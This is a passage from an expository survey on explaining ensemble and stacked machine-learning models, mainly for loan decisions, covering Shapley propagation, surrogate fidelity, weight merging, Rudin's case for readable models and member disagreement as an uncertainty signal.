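If a member gives $x$ and $b$ the same score, its term counts as zero. For every other member, the fractions add up to 1 across the features, so the feature credits always sum to the change in the stack's output.

The method repeats this for many reference cases and averages the results. Chen and colleagues show that using a single reference can distort the explanation. When they explained an image classifier by comparing photographs with an all-black image, black pixels got little credit even where the object was black.

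Here is an example with two members, whose scores are sums of separate contributions from income and debt.

| | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the reference case | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Change due to income | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Change due to debt | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Score of the applicant | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Suppose the second-level model multiplies the two scores, so that its output rises from 0.16 to 0.48. Raising member 1's score adds 0.16 if it happens first and 0.24 if it happens second, so member 1's credit is the average, 0.20. Member 2 gets the remaining 0.12. Income contributes 0.5 to member 1's rise of 0.4 and −0.1 to member 2's rise of 0.2, so its credit is 1.25 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.19. Debt's credit is −0.25 × 0.20 + 1.5 × 0.12 = 0.13.

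Finding the true Shapley values requires changing the features themselves instead of the scores. With only the applicant's income, the members output 0.9 and 0.3, and the product is 0.27. With only the applicant's debt, they output 0.3 and 0.7, and the product is 0.21. Income therefore adds 0.11 or 0.27, depending on whether it is added first or second, for an average of 0.19. Debt adds 0.05 or 0.21, for an average of 0.13. Propagation gives exactly these values, as it always does for a product of two members of this additive kind.

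Now suppose the second-level model approves the loan only if both scores exceed 0.5. The output rises from 0 to 1. Neither member's rise is enough without the other's, so each gets a credit of 0.5. Income then gets 1.25 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.375, and debt gets −0.25 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.625. But neither the applicant's income nor their debt is enough alone for approval, so the true values are 0.5 and 0.5. Propagation therefore makes debt look like the main reason for the approval, although the two features contributed equally.

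The error arises because the method gives equal weight to every part of a member's rise, whereas the second-level model's output changes only when the score crosses a threshold. The error can be much larger than in this example. Suppose a single member's score rises from 0.49 to 0.51 because income adds 0.3 and debt subtracts 0.28. If the second-level model approves anything above 0.5, propagation credits income with 15 and debt with −14, but the true values are 1 and 0. Averaging over many reference cases reduces these errors but doesn't remove them, and boosted trees, a common choice of second-level model, consist entirely of thresholds.

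### When each model belongs to a different company

Propagation makes these errors, but unlike exact methods, it doesn't require anyone to have access to the whole stack. This matters for consumer scores, such as credit and fraud scores, which one company sells and another feeds into its own model.

Chen and colleagues simulated such a chain with real applications for home-equity loans. They divided 22 features among a fraud model, a credit model and a bank model, and also gave the bank model the other two models' scores. Explaining the bank model alone showed that the fraud and credit scores were very important. That would be of little use to applicants, who can't see what goes into those scores.

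With propagation, the bank calculates how much each score contributed to its model's output and sends that number to the company that produced the score. The company divides the number among its own input features and sends the result back. In the simulation, this showed that the fraud score depended heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since their latest missed payment. The companies have to cooperate and use the same reference cases, but none of them has to hand over its model.

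Some information about the models could still leak. If the credit model is linear and the bank knows the features of the applicant and the reference cases, the bank can calculate the model's weights from a few explanations. A company that considers its weights a trade secret might therefore refuse to take part.

To test the method, Chen and colleagues explained the model's outputs for 1,000 applicants, replaced the features that received the most credit with their average values, and measured how much the outputs changed. Propagation did about as well as the best methods that sample the whole chain, and was several orders of magnitude faster. This is good evidence that it finds features that matter, but weaker evidence that the exact credits are accurate, which would matter if a lender had to rank its reasons.

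Another problem is that Chen and colleagues trained the bank model on scores that the fraud and credit models had produced for their own training data, not on out-of-fold predictions. The bank model may have learned to rely too much on those scores, which would make them look more important than they would in a carefully built stack. Chen and colleagues did use held-out data for the mortality stack.

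They describe propagation as better suited to debugging than to high-stakes decisions, for which they suggest exact methods or models that people can read directly. Lending is a high-stakes use, but they point out that neither alternative is feasible when the models belong to different companies.

### Valuing members with Troupe

Anyone building an ensemble by bagging, voting or stacking has to decide which members are worth having. Rozemberczki and Sarkar (2021), in *The Shapley Value of Classifiers in Ensemble Games*, address this question for ensembles that average probabilities and apply a threshold. They treat each case as a game, which a group of members wins if it is enough to classify the case correctly. If members join the group one at a time in random order, a member's Shapley value is the probability that it is the one that makes the group win. They use a second game to divide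 the blame in the same way for cases the ensemble gets wrong.

In the bank example, the three models output 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and their average of 0.7 was below the threshold of 0.75. Suppose the bank refused the loan, but the applicant would have repaid it. The outputs fell short of 1 by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. Dividing by three, the models contributed about 0.03, 0.07 and 0.20 to the error, and a total of 0.25 was enough to cause it. Only groups that include both the second and third models reach 0.25, so those two models each get half the blame and the first gets none. The second model shares the blame even though its 0.8 was above the threshold, because an output of 1 from it would have raised the average enough for approval.

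Exact values take too long to compute for large ensembles, so Rozemberczki and Sarkar's algorithm, Troupe, approximates them by assuming that the combined votes of random groups roughly follow a bell curve. On three data sets with nine classifiers each, its average error was under 5 per cent of the exact value in all but one case, where it was 8.18 per cent.

One experiment combined 1,000 neural networks with between 8 and 128 neurons each. The larger networks received more of the credit for correct decisions and more of the blame for wrong ones. A high Shapley value therefore shows that a member has influence, but both games are needed to tell whether that influence is good. Another experiment added random noise to the outputs of 10 trees in a forest of 20. Even a little noise lowered those trees' values considerably, so the method could help find a faulty or malicious member. Troupe was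 also used to choose a small group of trees from a forest of 50, and it beat the established methods on two of the three data sets.

Troupe requires the right answer for each case, so it can evaluate members on past loans but can't explain a decision about a new applicant. It also assumes equal weights and does not cover trained second-level models, for which each member's credit is harder to interpret.

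### Why similar members are hard to tell apart

Suppose two members give nearly the same score to every old loan, and both score a new applicant 0.2 higher than the reference case. If the second-level model gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.5, each member contributes 0.1 to the increase. With weights of 1 and 0, the first member contributes the whole 0.2. With weights of 2 and −1, the first contributes 0.4 and the second contributes −0.2. All three stacks produce practically the same outputs, so the old loans provide no reason to prefer one over another. Each set of attributions is faithful to its own stack, but they differ on whether the second member helped the applicant, hurt them or had no effect.

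Ting and Witten found an example of this when they combined a decision tree, naive Bayes and a nearest-neighbour model on a data set with ten categories. They fitted a linear second-level model in three ways, with error rates of 31.4, 31.4 and 31.3 per cent. But for the fourth category, the tree's weight was −0.33 in the unconstrained version and 0 in the version that ruled out negative weights. Ting and Witten preferred the version without negative weights because it is easier to read. That is a sensible reason, but it does not make that version more accurate about how useful the tree is.

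The weights are much easier to interpret when one member is clearly better than the rest. On a data set of spoken vowels, the nearest-neighbour model had an error rate of 2.6 per cent, compared with 22.7 and 51.0 per cent for the other two, and it received by far the largest weight in every category.

Feature attributions can be more stable than member attributions. If two members compute the same function of the features, income gets the same total credit whichever member the stack relies on. The ambiguity returns if the members use different features that usually go together, such as income in one and years in the current job in the other. A small change in training could then shift the credit from one member to the other and change the reason the bank gives the applicant.

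### A loan stack and its written explanations

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built and examined a complete system of this kind, using a public data set of 32,581 loan applications, about 22 per cent of which ended in default. They trained four boosted tree ensembles with different settings and one neural network, and used a separate small neural network to combine the five models' out-of-fold predictions.

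The stack reached an AUC of 0.9539 on applications not used to train it, against 0.9396 for a random forest, the best single model. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. The difference was statistically significant but mattered little in practice. At the chosen thresholds, the stack missed 364 of 1,422 defaults and wrongly refused 40 applicants, while the forest missed 370 and wrongly refused 44. If a missed default costs between 5 and 20 times as much as a wrongly refused loan, the stack reduces the total cost by less than 2 per cent. A logistic regression did much worse, missing 473 defaults and wrongly refusing 570 applicants, so the forest alone provided most of the benefit of a complex model.

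In exchange for those six defaults, the bank gives up a fast and exact explanation of the score. TreeSHAP would work on the forest but not on a stack that contains neural networks. Pratama and Tseng treated the whole stack as a black box and estimated Shapley values by sampling, for 100 applicants. They were right to explain the whole stack, since the attributions of any single member would describe a model that does not make the decision. But sampling is slower and adds noise, and these drawbacks do come from stacking.

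Most of the other problems Pratama and Tseng report have different causes. The members themselves largely agreed about which features mattered. The average Kendall's tau between pairs of members was 0.78, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated ones and −1 means opposite ones. All five members ranked loan grade and the size of the loan relative to income among their top three features.

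Two methods of explaining the same stack, SHAP and LIME, agreed less. SHAP estimates Shapley values. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an application, observes the stack's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them. Eight features appeared in both methods' top ten, but tau for their order was only 0.43, meaning that both methods gave the same order for 20 of the 28 possible pairs. Owning a home outright ranked first under LIME but eleventh under SHAP. The tau value is imprecise because it covers only eight features, but the disagreement comes from the methods, since both were applied to the same stack. Pratama and Tseng report this comparison only for the stack, so their results don't show whether SHAP and LIME would have agreed more closely on the forest.

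They also found that income's credit had its more common sign for only 53 per cent of the explained applicants, which they interpret as evidence that its direction is unstable. A nearly even split does not establish this, because a Shapley value compares an applicant with a reference group. Even in a simple model where more income always means less risk, income lowers the risk of applicants who earn more than the reference group and raises it for those who earn less, so one would expect a nearly even split. Showing instability would require finding opposite signs for similar incomes in otherwise similar applications. Pratama and Tseng do report that explanations varied widely within groups of similar applicants, which is better evidence, although they did not separate the variation caused by the stack from LIME's sampling noise.

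A record of previous default was one of the strongest features in the logistic regression but ranked sixteenth of seventeen in the stack. Pratama and Tseng explain that the lender's loan grade already reflects the applicant's credit history, so the separate record added little to the stack. A letter based on the attributions would therefore leave out an earlier default that had affected the decision through the grade. Like a consumer score, the grade is the output of an earlier assessment, but the attribution treats it as a raw fact.

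Pratama and Tseng then averaged the SHAP and LIME results and gave the four strongest factors to Phi-2, a small language model from 2023, with instructions to explain the decision in two or three sentences. They checked one explanation in detail, for an applicant who earned 92,000 dollars and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The stack estimated a 94 per cent chance of default. In the attributions, loan size was by far the largest factor, while the applicant's income, age and loan purpose each lowered the risk. Phi-2's explanation omitted loan size and listed the other three as raising the risk, although age was not among the four factors in the prompt.

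The prompt included the directions of the supplied factors, so stacking did not cause these errors. Pratama and Tseng suspect that Phi-2 relied on common assumptions about lending, such as that ventures are risky, instead of the numbers. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They state that one case gives no failure rate, and it is weak evidence of how often the much larger language models of 2026 would make the same mistake. But it shows that a carefully worded prompt does not guarantee an accurate text. They recommend that a program check every text before anyone sees it, confirming that it names only supplied factors, gives their directions correctly and includes the most important one. Such a check would have flagged this text, but it could not catch errors in the attributions themselves, which here were an average of two methods that disagreed.

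### Giving the second-level model explanations instead of scores

In *XStacking*, Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste (2025) propose a stack whose second-level model receives the members' explanations instead of their scores. For each case, every member produces a list of Shapley values, one per feature, and the second-level model learns from all the lists together. With five members and 17 features, it has 85 inputs instead of five. These inputs keep almost all the information in the scores, because a member's Shapley values add up to its score minus a constant. They also add information about how each feature contributed to the score. If two members both output 0.7, one because of income and the other because of a lack of debt, an ordinary second-level model receives the same number twice.

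The extra information improved accuracy. Garouani and colleagues compared XStacking with ordinary stacking on 29 data sets. With a support vector machine as the second-level model, XStacking was at least as accurate on 16 of the 17 classification tasks and more accurate on 11 of the 12 tasks that required predicting a number. With boosted trees, it was at least as accurate on 14 of the 17 classification tasks.

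They also call the method inherently interpretable, but the case for this is much weaker. The inputs have meaningful names, such as "member 2's credit for income", but support vector machines and boosted trees can combine 85 such inputs in ways nobody can follow. A positive credit for income from one member might lower the final score, as a high estimate from one network did in the mortality stack.

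The column names can also be misleading. Suppose a member multiplies income by debt, both measured from the average. Each feature gets half the product as its Shapley value, so doubling the debt doubles income's Shapley value. An explanation that attributes the final output to the "income" column would include part of the effect of debt. To find income's own effect, someone would still have to trace the output back through the Shapley calculation and the member, which is a longer path than in an ordinary stack.

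Garouani and colleagues' evidence for interpretability is that the features XStacking identified as important matched what experts would expect. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful to the model, and this test cannot detect that. A stronger test would change the features XStacking ranks highest and measure whether the final output changes as predicted. A linear second-level model would also help, because each of the 85 inputs would have a fixed weight that people could read.

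## Replacing many models with one

A bank that finds its ensemble hard to explain could try to replace it with one model. It could look for a single decision tree that gives every applicant the same result as the ensemble, or accept a small model that usually does. If the ensemble's members are neural networks, the bank could also average their weights, although engineers do this to save computation or gain accuracy, not to make the system easier to explain.

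### One tree with identical outputs

*Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) describes a search for the smallest single tree that gives the same output as a forest of voting trees for every possible input. Breiman and Shang had proposed "born-again" trees in 1996, but theirs only approximated the ensemble.

The method starts from the thresholds in the forest. If the trees test income at 30,000 and 50,000 and debt at 10,000, these thresholds divide all applicants into six boxes, and the forest's output is constant within each box. The algorithm then considers blocks of neighbouring boxes. A block with the same output throughout needs no further tests, so its depth is 0. For any other block, the algorithm tries each threshold as a split, solves the two smaller blocks in the same way, and keeps the split that gives the shallowest tree:

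$$\text{depth}(\text{block}) = 1 + \min_{\text{splits}} \max\bigl(\text{depth}(\text{left}), \text{depth}(\text{right})\bigr)$$

Different splits often lead to the same block, so the algorithm stores each result and reuses it. It also skips splits that cannot improve on the best one found so far. The problem is still NP-hard. Ten features with nine thresholds each give 10 billion boxes and about $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ blocks.

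Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. Finding the shallowest exact tree took about seven seconds on average, and finding the one with the fewest leaves took about four minutes. The average numbers of leaves were as follows.

| Data set | Whole forest | Shallowest exact tree | Exact tree with fewest leaves | Shallowest tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
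| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 890 | 36 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 47 | 120 | 37 | 31 |
| Credit (FICO) | 47 | 71 | 39 | 16 |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 43 | 20 | 12 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 170 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 451 | 215 | 22 |

The exact tree with the fewest leaves was smaller than the forest on three data sets, but on the other three it had 3 to 15 times as many leaves as the forest.

An exact tree can be so large because its branches have to track the vote count. Suppose a forest has 11 trees, each with one yes/no test on a different feature, for a total of 22 leaves. A single tree can stop testing only when one side has six votes, and it needs 924 leaves to cover every way this can happen. Replacing 21 such trees takes over 700,000 leaves. Yet the 11-tree forest is easy to understand as "at least six of these eleven conditions".

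Many leaves of an exact tree cover combinations that never occur in the training data, such as pregnant men. Vidal and colleagues pruned every split that had no training cases on one side. This cut the average number of leaves from 567 to 33, while accuracy fell only from 80.4 to 80.3 per cent. But the pruned tree is no longer guaranteed to match the forest, and it can differ for applicants unlike anyone in the training data.

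An unpruned exact tree fully explains the forest's decision in terms of the input features, because the test results along an applicant's path guarantee that decision. It doesn't explain what the forest's individual trees did. In one example, no tree in the forest began with the exact tree's first test.

### Approximate copies and fidelity

A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates a complex one so that people can read it instead. One way to build one is rule extraction. Each path through a decision tree is a rule, such as "if income is below 30,000 and debt is above 10,000, refuse". Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, point out that 500 boosted trees of depth 6 contain 32,000 rules, so extraction methods keep only a few and often shorten them.

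Another way is distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's outputs instead of the true outcomes. *X-TREPAN* (2015) describes TREPAN, an algorithm that distils a neural network into a decision tree. An ordinary tree runs short of training cases in its lower branches, but TREPAN can use the network to label more.

Fidelity measures how well a surrogate matches the original. For decisions, it is usually the share of cases in which both models give the same output. It differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with what happened. *RCProb* (2026) reports a fidelity of about 0.92 for a method that extracts an average of 20 rules from a random forest. A single decision tree had similar fidelity and took much less computation to fit.

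High overall fidelity can hide poor fidelity for a small group. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a bank's ensemble on 950 of 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 95 per cent. Sixty of the applicants are self-employed, and the ensemble's decisions about them depend mainly on how much their income varies from year to year. The surrogate, a small tree that tests only average income and debt, disagrees with the ensemble on 40 of these 60 applicants and on 10 of the other 940. Its fidelity is 99 per cent for the others but 33 per cent for the self-employed, so it gives the wrong explanation for most of the decisions about them. Even the 20 matching outputs may be coincidences, since the surrogate does not test income variation.

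An auditor who relied on this surrogate could also reach the wrong conclusion about discrimination. Suppose the ensemble approves 25 per cent of the self-employed applicants (15 of 60) and 70 per cent of the others. If the surrogate wrongly approves 40 more self-employed applicants and its errors for the others cancel out, its approval rates are 92 per cent for the self-employed and 70 per cent for the others, so a large disadvantage looks like an advantage. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove that a surrogate misstates the gap between two groups' approval rates by exactly the difference between its average errors for the two groups, counting wrong approvals as positive and wrong refusals as negative.

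They also measured fidelity on real data about income, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Fidelity for some disadvantaged groups was up to 21 per cent below the average. Giving these groups more weight when training the surrogate reduced the gaps but did not remove them.

A surrogate can also match an ensemble's outputs while using different variables. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 surrogate and rule-extraction methods on 11 simulations and 67 real data sets. In one simulation, where the outcome depended on an either-or combination of variables, RuleFit reproduced the forest's predictions best but was a poor match for the variables the forest used.

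The reverse also happened. The method that picks the forest's most typical tree came closest to the forest's use of variables in the classification simulations. But in one regression simulation, its tree's predictions were the furthest from the forest's, and the tree used all 92 variables that had no effect on the outcome. The tree is therefore misleading about which variables affect the outcome, though it may still describe the forest fairly, since the forest contained that tree. Mairhöfer and colleagues also required most of their surrogate trees to have at least 10 per cent of the training cases in each leaf, so those trees could not have a separate leaf for a group as small as the self-employed in the example above.

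Using an additive model as the surrogate gives one curve per feature, but the model must split the effect of a combination between the separate features. Suppose an ensemble subtracts 1 from the score of applicants who have both a low income and a large debt, and all four combinations of low or high income and small or large debt are equally common. The best additive surrogate subtracts 0.5 for a low income and 0.5 for a large debt, and adds a constant of 0.25. According to this surrogate, a low income counts against an applicant with a small debt, although it has no effect on the ensemble's score for that applicant.

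### Averaging weights instead of outputs

With neural networks, engineers can average the parameters, also called weights, instead of the outputs. If $f(x,\theta_i)$ is the output of network $i$ with weights $\theta_i$, the two methods compute

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x,\theta_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad f\Bigl(x,\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i\Bigr)$$

The first is an ensemble that runs $k$ networks. The second runs only one.

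Averaging the weights of linear models gives the same result as averaging their outputs, but for neural networks the results usually differ. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and then by another. Two such networks, one with weights 1 and 3 and the other with 3 and 1, both triple their input. Averaging their outputs also triples it, but averaging their weights gives 2 and 2, which quadruples it. In a much worse case, the networks have weights 2 and 2 and −2 and −2. Both quadruple their input, but averaging their weights gives a network that always outputs zero.

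Merging therefore works best when the networks' weights are already close, typically because they all started from the same pretrained model. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained 72 versions of one image model with different settings. They started with the weights of the most accurate version and averaged in those of another version only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall. The resulting "soup" classified 81.03 per cent of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 80.38 per cent for the best single version and 81.90 per cent for an ensemble. On five test sets with unusual kinds of images, the soup's average accuracy was 50.75 per cent, higher than the ensemble's 49.44 per cent.

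Language model developers now routinely merge weights. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a released base model that is a weighted average of the last six saved versions from one training run. *Command A* (2025) describes merging models that specialise in different skills as a core part of training. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) also describes merging specialists, but only after rescaling the weight changes from each one, dropping some at random, and erasing those that went against the majority.

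A merged model has no members to query, so it would never compute the bank's three separate scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. An auditor can still run the original models, called the parents, if the developer kept them, but their outputs play no part in the merged model's decision.

The parents' behaviour is also an unreliable guide to the merged model's. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, merged an instruction-following version of the language model Qwen2.5 with versions specialised in mathematics or code. On standard tests, the merged models mostly scored between their parents, but two of the more elaborate merging methods often produced models that scored below both. They also trained simple classifiers to detect linguistic information in the models' internal activity. Merged models often contained more information about word and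 sentence structure than either parent, and this correlated only weakly with their test scores. A classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so the extra information may not affect behaviour. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that merged models may show unsafe behaviours that none of their parents had, and that testing every possible input is infeasible.

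### Tracing a merged model to its parents

Identifying the models that went into a merge is easier than explaining the merged model's behaviour. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares a merged model with its three parents. The similarities were 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989 on a common measure of how closely two models' weights align, where 1 is a perfect match. These scores are strong evidence of shared ancestry, but they differ too little to reveal much about the size of each parent's contribution.

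*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) recovers each parent's proportion in a merged model by subtracting the weights of the base model the parents share. Suppose the base model has two weights, both 100. Parent A has 101 and 100, and parent B has 100 and 102. If the merged model has 100.3 and 101.4, it contains 30 per cent of A's change from the base and 70 per cent of B's. With real models, the method fits the proportions to about 500,000 sampled weights for each type of weight matrix. For one merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For another, it recovered how the proportions varied from layer to layer.

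The method needs a list of candidate parents, and it can give misleading results if the list is incomplete. When Bin Adil and Aamir listed a model's grandparents but left out its true parent, the fit gave one grandparent a share of 0.44. They note that over 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no documented parent, so a complete list may be hard to assemble.

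Comparing weights also cannot detect distillation, because the new model learns from the old one's outputs without copying its weights. *AttnDiff* includes a model built from three others, partly by distillation. The model's weight similarity was 0.9997 to one source, but only 0.02 and 0.00 to the other two.

Knowing exactly how a model was merged does not reveal how much each parent contributed to a particular answer. A parent that supplied 37 per cent of the weights did not necessarily contribute 37 per cent of the answer. In the tiny network above, each parent supplied half the weights and tripled the input when run alone, but the merged network quadruples it, which neither parent's behaviour explains.

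### Whether the ensemble was needed

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should usually train a readable model in the first place. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary, while at 90 per cent fidelity a tenth of the surrogate's explanations are wrong. Rudin also argues that simple models often predict about as well as forests, boosted trees and neural networks when the data has meaningful features such as income and age.

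One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences had similar error rates on data from a Florida county. COMPAS is not an ensemble, however. Experts designed it, and it is hard to inspect because it is secret.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A readable additive model performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Vidal and colleagues found that, on the FICO data, a pruned tree with about 16 leaves matched the forest's accuracy of 69.7 per cent, although that forest had only ten small trees.

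Rudin explains such results with the Rashomon set, the set of all models that are nearly as accurate as the best one:

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f : \text{error}(f) \le \text{error}(f_{\text{best}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

The argument is that limited data cannot identify a single best model. If a bank tests a model on 1,000 loans and finds it 85 per cent accurate, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from many models that are slightly better or worse. These models may work in very different ways. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include one simple enough to read.

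This makes a readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one. Rudin says only that a large Rashomon set "probably" contains simple models, and the set may be small for some tasks. Finding a simple model can also be computationally hard, and Rudin acknowledges that it can take considerable expertise.

On some tasks, ensembles are still measurably more accurate than simpler models. Liu and colleagues predicted household income from a survey with 4,000 respondents and 15,000 variables. Among new respondents, a tree with four rules explained 28 per cent of the variation, and an ensemble of 500 boosted trees explained 55 per cent. But ten rules extracted from the ensemble explained 50 per cent. This supports both sides, because a readable model came close to the ensemble but Liu and colleagues needed the ensemble to find it. They fitted the weights of the ten rules to the respondents' actual incomes,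 so the weighted rules are better seen as a new model than as an explanation of the ensemble.

In Pratama and Tseng's credit study, stacking did only slightly better than a forest, but the forest did far better than logistic regression. This is some evidence against Rudin's view, though a more flexible readable model might have done as well as the forest. For images, Rudin cites networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with typical examples, and reports that they are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. But Wortsman and colleagues' ensemble beat their best single network by 1.5 percentage points, so a readable network that matches a single ordinary network may still be less accurate than an ensemble.

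Rudin proposes that organisations selling black-box models for high-stakes decisions should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A bank that wanted to use an ensemble would then have to show how much more accurate the ensemble was than a readable model.

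## Disagreement between members as a warning

Replacing an ensemble with one model also removes a possible warning, which is disagreement between the members. A loan officer who sees that the bank's three models disagree can review the application by hand, without knowing how any of them works. This is the strongest argument that combining models helps oversight. However, the models may all make the same mistake, and then the officer gets no warning.

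### Noise and missing knowledge

A model may give an applicant a 0.5 probability of repaying for two reasons. Similar applicants may repay only half the time, which is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, and more training data of the same kind would not reduce it. Or the model may have learned from too few similar applicants, which is epistemic uncertainty, and more data could reduce it. A single output of 0.5 does not distinguish between the two.

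A deep ensemble is a simple way to separate cases where the training data settle the answer from cases where the data are sparse. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several neural networks of the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They recommended using five networks and averaged the networks' probabilities. The networks should all arrive at the same answer when the data settle it, but random differences in training can lead them to different answers when the data are sparse.

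The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, written $H$. For a yes/no outcome it is 1 bit when the probability is 0.5 and 0 when the outcome is certain. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the standard formula for $M$ members with outputs $p_1, \dots, p_M$:

$$\text{disagreement} = H\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m\Bigr) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty of the averaged output. The second is the average uncertainty of the individual members, which estimates the noise.

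| Members' outputs | Average | Total | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

The first two applicants get the same average prediction. For the first, every member gives about a 50% chance of repayment. For the second, each member is fairly confident, but some predict repayment and others predict default, so more data about similar applicants would probably help.

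Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported in 2016 that their ensembles were more uncertain about inputs unlike the training data, which is what a warning signal should do. Jain and Bates later compared the effect of new random seeds with the effect of resampling the training data. The seeds accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty in their tests, and deep ensembles captured that part. But when all members learn from the same 10,000 loans, their disagreement doesn't measure how much the output would change with a different 10,000.

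*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides a language model's avoidable error into two parts. Pooling the members' predictions removes the part that is visible as disagreement. The other part remains and is invisible, because it includes the errors that all members share. Both parts shrink as models grow, but the invisible part shrinks faster. For one family of models, the fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by about 31 per cent and the invisible part by about 42 per cent. Disagreement would therefore reveal a growing share of the avoidable error, though the strength of this trend depends on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is. Disagreement was also higher on specialised material such as chess games and formal proofs, which fits the finding from 2016.

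Running several members takes more computation than running one. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a larger single model can match an ensemble's performance. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that most of their ensembles predicted text less accurately than one larger model with the same total number of parameters, although the gap narrowed with size.

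Ensembles that take less compute to train give a weaker signal. Members that share the first half of their training disagree about 63 per cent less than members trained fully separately. If they share most of their training and then train only small add-on sets of weights, a technique called LoRA, disagreement falls by a further factor of two to four. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also rewarded members for disagreeing, and disagreement rose, but mainly because each member got worse.

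### Asking a second language model

Few developers can afford to train a large language model five times, but anyone can ask models from several companies the same question. The usual check on a single model is to ask it a question repeatedly and see whether the answers vary. This fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) adds a second measurement. It takes the similarity among a model's own answers and subtracts their similarity to other models' answers. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, adding this measurement raised the AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Guessing would score 0.5, so the result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is still poor. The method also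 improved results for five small models on ten tasks, with the same total number of sampled answers. Disagreement was least informative for tasks such as summarising, where models can give different answers that are all correct.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a method that needs less computation, in which the second model only reads the first model's answer. The second model computes the probability it would have given each token, and a low probability counts as surprise. For a one-token answer, a probability of 0.02 gives a surprise score of 1/0.02 = 50, and a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 1.25. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, this score had an average AUC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. A second model of similar ability worked about as well there as a stronger one. But on some pairs of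 models answering trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty worked better.

Patterns of right and wrong answers can also have causes other than knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) points out that a model that tends to choose the letter A will seem to know the questions whose correct answer is A. Two models that tend to choose different letters could therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to the subject.

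### Answering only when the members agree

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) used disagreement between models to decide when a system should not answer. They first measured how much retraining changes a model's outputs by training hundreds of networks on each of seven data sets, varying only the random seed, and comparing small groups of them. On German Credit, a data set of loan applicants with only 800 training cases, at least two of 24 networks disagreed on 57 per cent of the test cases, so the decision for those applicants depended on the arbitrary choice of seed. On the other six data sets, the figure was between 4 and 10 per cent.

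A selective ensemble takes a vote and then applies a statistical test. The test calculates how often the votes would split at least this unevenly by chance if a retrained model were equally likely to output either of the two leading labels. If the result is more than 5 per cent, the ensemble abstains. With ten members and two labels, the ensemble answers on a 9 to 1 vote, because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 2.1 per cent of the time. It abstains on an 8 to 2 vote, for which the figure is 10.9 per cent. Five members are too few for the ensemble ever to answer, because even a unanimous vote would happen by chance 6.25 per cent of the time. With 20 members, 15 votes for one label are enough.

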